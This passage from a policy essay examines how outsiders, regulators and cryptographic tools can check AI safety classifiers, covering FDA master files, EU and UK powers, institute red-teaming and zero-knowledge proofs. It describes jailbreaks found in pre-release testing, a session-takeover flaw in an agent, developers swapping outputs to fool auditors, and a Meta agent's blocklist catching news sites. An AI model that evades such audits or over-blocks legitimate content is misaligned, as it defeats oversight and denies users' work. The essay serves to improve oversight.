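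Access mattered far more when the developer cheated. In another experiment, the developer sometimes replied with the classifier's output for a different input, and the auditor had to spot the swap. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no decision did no better than chance, with an area under the curve of about 0.50, however many queries they made. That figure rose by 0.08 when they also saw the classifier's score and by about another 0.11 when they saw its internal activity, so even the best-informed auditors were far from reliable on average.

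Since scores also help attackers, a company could show them to an auditor and not to every user.

More access doesn't make up for an unrepresentative test. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognize when large language models lie. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged an area under the curve of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

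The experiments on groups and swapped answers used classifiers with just five inputs, which are much simpler than any classifier that reads text. The group test also measured a difference in average outputs rather than in false positive rates. The contrast between the two tasks still plausibly holds for larger systems, because an error rate is a property of outputs, while a single yes-or-no answer carries almost no information about where it came from.

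Outside auditors can also avoid special treatment by concealing who they are. They can send unpublished test cases from ordinary accounts and compare the results with those from an account that the company knows about. A company would find it hard to cheat on tests that it can't distinguish from normal use. But this works only if the company's terms allow such accounts, and the company can still change the classifier after the test.

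### What X's published code left out

X (formerly Twitter) voluntarily released much of the code that chooses and filters posts for its main feed in 2023, and updated it in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (November 2026) reported how much of the system they could audit from that release.

The code is about 615,000 lines long, so they worked backwards from the finished feed, tracing each decision to the data, setting or model that produced it. They also checked that each part was connected to the current feed, because X had left old code in place. Without this check, they would have mistaken 36 references in disused code for missing pieces of the live system.

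Some rules were completely visible. For example, the main ranking system drops any post more than 48 hours old. The code also shows that Grok, X's language model, can attach 13 labels and other annotations to each post, and that four filters can remove posts Grok marks as gore, adult content, spam or violence. One label gives a post's political leaning. A code comment describes this label as "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used it for ranking or filtering.

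The working code depended in 13 places on something X had not published, including Grok's instructions, the definitions of its labels and the model that ranks posts. The published code sets all 30 ranking weights to zero and turns the Grok filters off, but X can change these settings on its own servers. Readers therefore can't tell from the code whether the spam filter is running or how many legitimate posts it removes.

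Outsiders also can't be sure what a label means from its name. Bekavac and Mayer point to files from Muse, a Meta AI agent, in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the New York Times and the BBC. Publishing Grok's instructions and weights would help, but an auditor who reran the model on the same post might get a different label, so checking past decisions would also require X's stored results.

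Bekavac and Mayer accept that X may have good reasons for some of the omissions. Ranking weights are commercially valuable, and spammers could exploit a full description of the spam rules. But nobody can judge whether those reasons apply to a particular omission without seeing what X left out. Grok's definition of spam might be a detailed list of warning signs that would help spammers, or a single vague sentence that would embarrass X, and the release would look the same either way. The release also omits error rates for Grok's labels, which would have helped users understand the filters without helping spammers much.

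## What do regulators and appointed auditors get to see in confidence?

Only someone who has read Grok's unpublished spam rules can judge whether X had a good reason to withhold them. Governments often give that job to a regulator or an auditor, who reads the material and promises to keep it confidential. The FDA has long had a similar arrangement for secrets that belong to a supplier and that the device maker isn't allowed to see.

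### The device master file

Suppose a company makes an implant with a coating that it buys from a chemical firm. The FDA needs to know what is in the coating, but the chemical firm doesn't want its customer to have the formula. FDA's *Device Master Files* explains that the supplier can send the formula directly to the agency in a master file, and the agency replies with a reference number. The supplier then writes a letter that lets the agency consult the file for one named device, and the device maker includes the letter in its application.

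The FDA's reviewers can read the whole file, but the device maker sees only the letter, the file number and whatever else the supplier chooses to share. The supplier can restrict the permission further in the letter, but can't withdraw it once the FDA has approved the device.

The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a master file as "a reference source that a person submits to FDA". The file can cover factories, materials, parts, packaging, and laboratory or clinical data. The FDA doesn't prescribe its contents or approve it, but won't accept a file that has no substance or contains nothing confidential.

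Under this arrangement, an incomplete or incorrect file may hurt the device maker's application, and the device maker can't read the file to find the problem. If a supplier changes its product, the device maker may also end up selling a different device from the one the FDA approved, so the agency tells suppliers to warn their customers before making changes.

Under freedom-of-information law, the FDA applies the same test to information in a supplier's master file as to the device maker's own papers, so putting information in a master file doesn't make it more secret. Anything the supplier has already published stays open to disclosure.

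### A file for foundation models

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked whether the developers of foundation models should use the same system. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, that other companies adapt for their own products. A medical device built on one inherits much of its behaviour. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, notes that the model's developer may decide matters such as refusals, content policies and version control, while the device maker has little access to the details.

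The FDA has suggested a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". It could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known limitations and failures, its scores on health-related tests and its results for different groups of patients. It could also cover safety guardrails, whether audit logs are available, and the developer's commitments about updates. Safety classifiers would presumably count as guardrails. Hall Render's list of the file's possible contents doesn't include error rates for guardrails, so a developer might describe its classifiers at length without reporting how many harmful requests they miss.

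A device maker might offer a chatbot that advises patients on their medicines and runs on another company's model. Suppose the chatbot refuses 3% of ordinary questions about doses, and the device maker can't tell whether the cause is a classifier, the model's training or the device maker's own instructions. The model's developer knows that one of its classifiers is designed to detect people planning an overdose, but has never tested that classifier on this product. An FDA reviewer with both companies' documents could see that the classifier might be causing the refusals and ask the device maker for more tests on dose questions. Under the present system, the reviewer may have only the device maker's document.

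FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states in its disclaimer that it is neither draft nor final guidance and that it doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting a file would not authorize the model for any device use, and that each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

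Formal rules may be a long way off. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. The agency was already approving individual change control plans by 2020, before Congress had created a legal basis for them, so practice could again run ahead of the rules. A developer doesn't need to wait in any case. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recalls that FDA staff suggested the existing master file system for a third-party model back in 2024. (Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares FDA applications for a fee.)

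The same paper's ideas about testing matter more for classifiers than the file does. The FDA would test the finished device as patients or doctors use it, with the guardrails in place, rather than the foundation model alone. One of ten proposed groups of tests checks whether the device stays within its intended scope when users try to trick or pressure it. A device can also fail these tests by refusing too much, so the agency would examine both kinds of error. The scorers, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of the device maker and the foundation model's developer.

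Updates are harder to deal with because the developer of a foundation model can change it, or a classifier around it, without asking the companies whose devices depend on it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA asked how device makers should detect such changes. Innolitics had proposed rerunning a fixed test every night. This would catch changes that affect the test cases, but it might miss a small shift in a classifier's threshold. A promise in the master file to give advance notice of changes would help more, if the developer keeps it.

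### Would developers file?

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The FDA itself raised the central problem with master files when it wrote that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asked what would make a voluntary file useful.

The argument in favour is mostly practical. One file could serve every device built on the same model, so the developer would answer the FDA's questions once and the device makers wouldn't have to guess. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to a gel capsule whose maker tells the FDA, but not the drug company that fills it, what the capsule is made of (MedTech Dive). Innolitics thinks a good file could also give a model developer an advantage over its rivals.

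Developers might not bother to cooperate, because they have less to lose than capsule makers. A capsule maker depends on drug companies and loses their business if it refuses, whereas medical devices are a small market for a company that sells a chatbot worldwide. A capsule's recipe, unlike a chatbot, also stays the same for years. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

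Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want to put the responsibility on developers, who they say are best equipped to evaluate these tools. A master file would partly do that, but the hospital would know only that the FDA had consulted a file.

Business groups mostly worry about the wider plan. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include both device makers and foundation model providers, supports rigorous testing but wants industry and standards bodies to help write the standards. It warns that a badly designed framework could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful tools. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA may need new legal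 powers for some of the monitoring it is considering after a device goes on sale. Without those powers, an update commitment in a master file would be hard to enforce.

If filing were purely voluntary, the developers with the best results would probably be the ones to file. The FDA could change that without a new law by treating a missing file as a gap in the evidence for a device. Device makers would then have a reason to choose a model whose developer had filed, which would put developers that hadn't filed at a disadvantage. The policy would also hurt small device makers that have no influence over a large AI company.

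### Regulators that can demand access

European and British regulators can require developers to disclose information. The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office, unless the models are free and open-source and pose no systemic risks. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the code of practice, developers send the AI Office a report on safeguards that includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but the act still applies to it.

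Reviewers can usefully ask for a random sample of the requests a developer counted as harmful when it tested a classifier. A developer that reports a 95% success rate may have included vague or easy requests. Even five examples can show a reviewer what kind of request the developer counted, though they are too few to confirm the rate.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to give access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine developers for giving misleading answers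 or refusing access.

The Commission doesn't have to announce its requests for documents, so the public may not learn of its early uses of these powers. Fines are likely to take longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. That fine concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not the accuracy of moderation. During the case, in January 2025, the Commission used its powers to request internal documents about X's recommendation algorithm and access to some of the company's technical interfaces.

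In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require an online service to hand over information, run a test or demonstrate in real time how an algorithm works. Ofcom can also appoint a "skilled person" to examine the service at the company's expense. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and managers can face prosecution over false or missing information. These powers are well suited to examining a classifier, because an official could choose the test cases and watch the results without taking a copy of it. But Parliament wrote the act mainly for services that host users' posts or search the web, and as passed in 2023 it didn't cover every private conversation with a chatbot.

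The act also lets Ofcom order a service to use accredited technology to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material, but only if the technology meets minimum accuracy standards that a government minister has approved and published. In December 2024 Ofcom consulted on an accreditation process built around an audit of the developer's evidence, and considered adding independent performance tests. The evidence about a particular product can stay confidential.

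Such a standard is difficult to write. Even a tool with a specificity of 99.9% would flag a million of every billion harmless messages. A standard that ignored the base rate and the consequences of a flag could accredit a tool for private messages because it had performed well in a very different setting. A better test also wouldn't satisfy privacy campaigners who object to scanning private messages at any level of accuracy.

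### Institutes that test by agreement

The most detailed confidential examinations of AI safeguards have come from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither has the power to demand anything from developers, and both test models under agreements with them.

In September 2025 Anthropic described what it had shared with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. They received early versions of its classifiers before release, and versions of Claude with all, some or none of the safeguards switched on. They also received documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, detailed rules on forbidden content, and the classifiers' scores as the tests ran. One of the universal jailbreaks they found disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic rebuilt part of its system instead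 of fixing only that flaw.

OpenAI gave the British institute similar help with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and received more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed them within a business day.

Unlike outsiders, testers with this access can compare versions of the model to tell a classifier's block from a trained refusal, which Okonkwo and colleagues could not do for Fable. They can also use the scores to see that an attack is getting closer to success while the classifier still blocks it.

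The institutes depend on companies continuing to invite them to test. A company can end the arrangement, choose which models to submit or give the testers too little time, and neither institute can stop a release. The institutes also have some incentive to keep their criticism private. The British institute's trends report gives industry-wide results without naming the models behind its figures, and accounts of what the institute found in particular classifiers come mostly from the companies.

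### Auditors under contract

A company can also hire a private auditor, and the contract determines what the auditor sees and may publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about the model's training. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve its report. Readers can still learn from such a report, but they have to trust that the company would have approved an unfavourable one.

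An auditor with access to logs can measure some errors that an outsider can't, because other people's flagged conversations are private. The classifier in the earlier example screens a million conversations and flags 10,940 of them, but only 950 correctly, which gives a positive predictive value of 8.7%. An auditor who reads 500 randomly chosen flags can estimate that value to within about 2.5 percentage points.

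Misses are harder to find. The 50 harmful conversations that the classifier missed are scattered among 989,060 that it did not flag, so an auditor who read 10,000 of these at random would have only about a 40% chance of finding even one. The classifier's scores can narrow the search. Suppose 40 of the 50 are among the 20,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold. An auditor who reads 10,000 of those should find about 20 misses. The other ten, which the classifier scored as plainly harmless, would probably stay hidden, and they may include the most skilful attacks. Auditors with access to logs therefore still need people to write new attacks.

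The medical device industry has opposed private testing on top of government review. AdvaMed, its American lobby group, argues that the FDA can regulate generative AI with its existing powers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The American College of Radiology disagrees and wants new pathways. AdvaMed also warned that proposed outside "assurance labs" could duplicate the FDA's work, raise costs and put data and intellectual property at risk (24x7 Magazine, *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*). The duplication objection is weaker for safety classifiers, because no agency reviews most of them before release.

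The table compares the arrangements, including the American framework for testing models before release.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Must the company take part? | What the public gets | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA master file | FDA reviewers read the supplier's file; the device maker doesn't | No, but a device may need the file for approval | The usual summary of the device | FDA can reject the device |
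| Proposed file for foundation models | The same, for a model's design, failures and guardrails | No | Undecided | None proposed for not filing |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office sees documents and risk reports, and can demand access to the model | Yes | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall |
| EU Digital Services Act | The Commission and yearly auditors see data and explanations of algorithms | Yes, for the largest platforms | Redacted audit and risk reports | Up to 6% of turnover |
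| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom sees information, tests and demonstrations | Yes, for services the act covers | What Ofcom decides to publish | Up to £18 million or 10% of revenue; prosecution |
| UK and US institutes | Whatever the company agrees to show | No | Selected findings | None |
| Private auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Usually no; yes in Illinois from 2028 | Whatever the contract or law allows | Depends on the contract or law |
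| US pre-release framework | Federal officials get the model up to 30 days early | Officially no | Neither methods nor results | None published |

### A test with secret rules

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most powerful models. The order stated that it was not intended to require licences. According to Semafor, the White House said in August that it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for judging cybersecurity risks, but did not plan to publish the details. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

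The secrecy extends beyond the evidence on a particular model. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that drew on reporting by Axios, the government would not disclose which companies the framework covers, the criteria it uses, the reasoning behind its decisions, or the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to the models. FDA reviewers also read confidential applications, but anyone can look up the rules they apply and the devices they have authorized.

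A Semafor columnist defends the government's secret tests, though the column isn't an official statement of the government's reasons. The columnist argues that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so there is no proper safety test to hide. On this view, the tests are really meant to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, especially in offensive hacking and defence, and a government would keep that knowledge private anyway. The columnist concedes that secret tests don't inspire confidence and that drug and car regulators don't use them.

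Another reason to keep test questions secret is that developers train models on public text, so a published question can end up in the training data and no longer measure what it was meant to. The FDA lists this contamination among the problems with public tests for medical AI. A government that published its hacking tasks would soon need new ones, and might suggest methods to attackers.

Cato accepts that officials should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It objects to hiding the rest, such as the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria. Without this information, outsiders can't judge whether the evaluators are competent, and they may suspect favouritism whenever a company passes or fails. Cato also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model.

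The critics have the better argument about definitions and general criteria. Attackers gain nothing from knowing which models the government tests, and developers need to know the rules to follow them. The case for secrecy holds for test questions, detailed findings and perhaps the exact level of hacking ability that worries officials. If the framework only gives the government advance warning, the government should not present the result as an approval. In practice, the distinction between warning and approval has become less clear. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in October Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the framework as de facto licensing.

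Anthropic's experience in June is the main reason to doubt that the framework is voluntary. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare. Both returned on 1 July.

Anthropic restored Fable with a new classifier that flagged more harmless requests during coding and debugging, which suggests the classifier was meant to guard against hacking. A weakness in the earlier classifiers may have contributed to the withdrawal, but the evidence is circumstantial. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. If weak classifiers had been the only concern, officials could have left Mythos 5 alone, so the models' abilities, or who could use them, probably mattered as well.

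Because the framework is secret, other developers cannot use it to learn what a cybersecurity classifier must achieve to satisfy the government. Programmers whose harmless requests are blocked by the new classifier have no way to find out whether officials required such a strict setting or Anthropic chose it as a precaution.

### Capture, expertise and leaks

Confidential review works only if the reviewer is willing to object. Private auditors have a reason not to object because they want the next contract, and government institutes have one because they want access to the next model. When nobody else can see the evidence, reviewers are more likely to end up serving the company they are supposed to check, a problem known as capture.

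For more than a decade TÜV Rheinland, a private German inspector of medical devices (a "notified body"), audited the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. The auditors had a right to see confidential documents, but the documents were false, and PIP hid the evidence before the auditors' announced visits. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

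A safety auditor who relies on a company's description of its classifiers can miss gaps in their coverage, even if the company is honest. An auditor who worked from Anthropic's list of risks would have missed the contractor platforms where its biology classifiers were off. To find that gap, the auditor would have had to ask for a list of every place where people could reach the model, then send a harmful test request through each.

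Reviewers also need the right expertise. Those who know medicine or consumer law may not know how to attack a classifier, and people who do can earn far more at an AI company. The British institute has hired such people, which helps explain why its tests have found so much. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that with generative AI "we're moving past a place where you can really see completely under the hood". Reviewers who can't fully see how a product works may learn more from a well-designed test of the finished product than from extensive documentation of its architecture.

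Documents submitted to regulators can also leak. In December 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and stole documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their Covid-19 vaccine. Some appeared online within weeks, and the agency said that part of the correspondence had been altered before it was posted. A file on a foundation model's guardrails and known failures would be a tempting target, because one theft could help people attack every product that uses the model.

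Reviewers can reduce this risk by keeping less of the confidential material. Illinois will let developers keep the unredacted documents on their own premises while the auditor reads them, and Ofcom can watch a demonstration without receiving the classifier. An FDA file could describe the kinds of failure and leave out the prompts that cause them. But a reviewer who can't keep a copy will find it harder to compare the company's next version with the last.

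### What a reviewer could publish

A reviewer can keep a classifier's weights and test cases secret and still publish much about the review. A useful summary would give the version tested, the dates, the number and source of the test cases, the error rates and their uncertainty, and anything the reviewer asked for and didn't get. A customer would learn much more from reading, for example, that an independent team chose 460 harmful requests and the classifier flagged 95% of them, plus or minus two percentage points, than from a statement that an expert has examined the safeguards.

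The method should be published too. If Epic's customers had known that its accuracy figure was based on billing codes, their doctors could have objected without seeing the formula. Britain's published accuracy standard follows the same principle. The American framework could follow it too if the government released its definitions and general criteria but kept the hacking tasks secret.

Readers also need to know how thorough the review was. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now heads an institute for AI auditing, and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. For a classifier, a low level might mean that the auditor tested the public product for two weeks and read the company's documents. A high level might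 require random samples from live logs, unannounced tests and a continuing check that the classifier runs on every platform. Both auditors could truthfully report that they had found no serious problem, and without the stated level, readers would not know that the first had much less chance of finding one.

A company that can veto the report can defeat these arrangements. The simplest protection is a contract or law that lets the company request redactions on stated grounds but gives the auditor the final decision on the findings. It would also help if someone other than the company chose the auditor, though a government that chose badly would bring back the worry about favouritism. Companies may offer less access when they can't control the report, which is a serious problem for institutes that rely on voluntary access. A regulator with a legal right of access can publish an unwelcome result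 without losing future access.

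## Can a classifier be checked without revealing it?

When a reviewer examines a classifier in confidence, the public has to trust the reviewer's judgement and the company has to trust the reviewer not to leak anything. Cryptography and special hardware can replace part of that trust. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chatbot's self-harm classifier flags at least 90% of messages from people at risk. It has 1,000 such messages, which it keeps secret so it can reuse them next year. The company won't hand over the classifier's weights or instructions. The regulator still needs to know that the classifier it tests is the one now running in the product, that the reported count is true, and that the test messages haven't leaked to the company.

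### Why the evaluator needs secrecy too

Most proposals for outside testing protect only the company's secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that the evaluators' secrets need protection too. A company that got hold of the 1,000 test messages could train the classifier on them.

A company can sometimes cheat on a test by knowing only how it is run. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognized emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and fully cleaned the exhaust only then. An AI company wouldn't need such software to cheat, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

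Evaluators normally send their questions through the company's servers, so the company could record every question. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep their data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that the promise was kept. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back their fully private set.

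After one early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach, which is a reason to let the company watch. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then waste time rediscovering what the company already knows. Their preference seems right for the self-harm test, where the regulator only has to count flags and a leak would ruin the test set.

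### A published fingerprint

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment. The company puts the classifier's weights, instructions and threshold into one file, adds a long random number, and computes a short string from the file, called a fingerprint, which it publishes before the test. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. Without the random number, someone who had everything except the threshold could discover it by trying every plausible value until the fingerprint matched.

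The regulator can publish a fingerprint of its 1,000 messages at the same time. If the company later disputes the result, a judge can use the fingerprint to check whether the regulator swapped in harder messages.

A commitment, which is a fingerprint of the classifier file, stops the company from changing the classifier unnoticed between the test and a later inspection. It doesn't show that the classifier is accurate or that the product uses it. An inspector with confidential access would still have to compare the fingerprint with the file on the company's servers.

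Fingerprinting an ordinary file takes almost no time, but a commitment that also supports the proofs described below takes longer. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and several universities released in November 2026, needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model with 400 billion parameters. That commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

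### A test inside sealed hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The regulator's test could run in one as follows:

1. The company and the regulator agree on a short test program, and both inspect it.
2. The enclave loads the program and sends both sides a signed statement of what it has loaded. The key for the signature comes from the chip's manufacturer.
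3. The company sends the classifier and the regulator sends the messages, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the classifier on every message, counts the flags and deletes both files. It releases a signed result, such as 930 flags out of 1,000, with the fingerprints of the classifier and the test set.

The regulator learns the count without seeing the classifier, and the company never sees the messages. But the regulator can trust the signature only if it can trust the chip. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that using an enclave means trusting the manufacturer's keys and software, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that the protection Nvidia declares for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. If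 the company being tested owns the machine, it could attempt such an attack, so a regulator would do better to put the machine in a building that neither side controls.

Enclaves add little computing time, because the chip does the ordinary calculation inside a protected area. In 2024, Phala Network, which sells this kind of computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language model queries on an H100.

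There has been at least one trial, a 2024 proof of concept that Bucknall and colleagues describe. It could run only benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Counting flags on a fixed test set is a kind of benchmark, so the limit to benchmarks would matter less to the regulator than to researchers who want to explore a model freely. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) propose combining enclaves with confidentiality contracts and supervised visits, though they consider testing on the company's premises unfeasible for now.

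### A proof that needs no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. The company writes the classifier's calculation as a long list of equations, each linking a number to earlier ones. It then encodes all the numbers so that a single false one would change much of the encoded data, and commits to the result. The regulator's software checks a few randomly chosen places in that data, which catches a false calculation almost every time. Random masks keep these checks from revealing the classifier's weights.

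For the self-harm test, the company publishes its commitment before it receives the messages. It then returns an answer for each message, with a proof that the committed classifier gave that answer. The regulator counts the flags.

This protects the weights but not the test set, because the company has to read the test messages to run the classifier. Bucknall and colleagues found the same gap in two earlier proposals to use zero-knowledge proofs in audits. The regulator would need new messages every year, whereas with the enclave it could reuse the old ones.

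Until recently these proofs were also too slow. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called them infeasible for large models (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*). The table shows how long several systems take, with text length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The systems ran on different hardware, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Text covered | Time to produce the proof | Hides the weights? |
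|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch | Yes |

The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is mainly about proving how a company trained a model, and the time it reports excludes the commitment to the weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the model Anthropic used took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

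At FlashProve's speed, proofs for 1,000 messages of up to 1,024 tokens would take about 2.6 hours on one H100. The regulator would download about 19 gigabytes and need almost five hours to check the proofs on an ordinary server. That is practical for a yearly test, even of a classifier far larger than companies are likely to use. Proving every decision in a product would be much less practical, because a million conversations of that length would take 108 days on one H100. Each proof takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as the answer itself.

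### Does the proof describe the real classifier?

Commercial models calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the last digits can change with the hardware or the number of requests being handled. FlashProve and Sable need exact results, so their proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. A classifier doesn't have to choose among thousands of tokens, so it would probably agree with its whole-number version more often, but messages that score close to the threshold could still get a different answer. A company can avoid this mismatch by running the whole-number version in its product, as Solberg has in mind, if it accepts some loss of accuracy.

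Song proposes checking the original calculation instead, by sampling parts of it and allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation on every answer and still pass. Stricter settings require more resources.

By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely one. This limitation matters less for classifiers than for chatbots, because one token is a small part of a chatbot's reply but could be the whole output of a classifier that answers "flag" or "allow". If the classifier produces a score, the proof would also have to cover the comparison with the threshold.

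FlashProve is still a prototype, and Anthropic tested it on a general language model, not a safety classifier. The developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the method's main guarantees. According to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the verified version and the running code match.

A regulator that already has confidential access can use checks that need less computation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds but reveals the weights it checks. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which a checker with its own copy of the weights can use to detect changes to the model or the prompt.

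### Catching a swap after the test

A company could pass the test with its committed classifier and then run a cheaper one in the product. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a way to detect this by attaching proofs to individual answers. To save computing, the company could instead record every classifier decision, publish a commitment to the record each day, and then prove that the committed classifier made the decisions in a random sample the regulator picks afterwards.

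The number of proofs the regulator needs depends on how often the two classifiers disagree. If the cheaper classifier gives a different answer from the committed one in one conversation out of 10,000, the regulator needs about 30,000 proofs for a 95% chance of catching a disagreement. One H100 could produce those in a little over three days. Where the two classifiers agree, the company can produce a valid proof for the committed classifier after the fact, but the user still got the decision that classifier would have made.

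The sample can include only conversations in the record, so a sample from the public product would have missed the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biology classifiers were off. Proofs about the chatbot's main model wouldn't have helped either, because a separate classifier needs its own commitment. A proof that the classifier flagged a message also doesn't show that the product acted on the flag, and Adam Raine's parents say OpenAI's product failed to do so. The company would have to prove that the product acted too.

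### A precedent from secret image lists

Researchers have worked out public checks in more detail for secret lists of forbidden images. In August 2021 Apple announced a system to compare photos uploaded to iCloud with a list of known child abuse images. It used image fingerprints that stay the same when someone resizes or filters a picture. According to *SoK* (2022), users couldn't see the list or find out which of their photos had matched, and Apple couldn't examine an account's matches until they passed a set number. Security researchers soon found unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Critics also worried about what else might be added to a list that nobody could inspect.

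*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes three checks on an image-matching system that keep its hash list secret. Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, the operator can prove that a particular lawful image isn't on the list, and users eventually learn if the system wrongly matched one of their photos.

All three would be useful for the self-harm classifier. Suicide-prevention charities could read its rules in confidence and sign the commitment. The company could prove that the classifier doesn't flag certain harmless messages, such as a charity's advice to worried parents. People whose messages it wrongly flagged could find out after a delay. But the second check is weaker for a classifier than for a list. Proving that an image isn't on the list settles the question for that image, while a parent who rewords the charity's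 advice may still trigger the classifier.

Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical and efficient, but write that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software. Apple never properly tested the idea. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) recounts that the company said in August 2023 it had dropped its system because it could not build it without endangering users' security and privacy.

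### A correct answer to the wrong test

A valid proof of a classifier's test result can still mislead the public, just as a valid proof of Epic's billing-code figure would have misled hospitals. Suppose the regulator has proof that the classifier flagged 930 of the 1,000 messages, and that 900 of those messages say outright that the writer wants to die while 100 only hint at it. The classifier could have reached 930 by catching 99% of the explicit messages and 39% of the hints. In a product where half of the messages from people at risk are hints, the same classifier would catch 69%.

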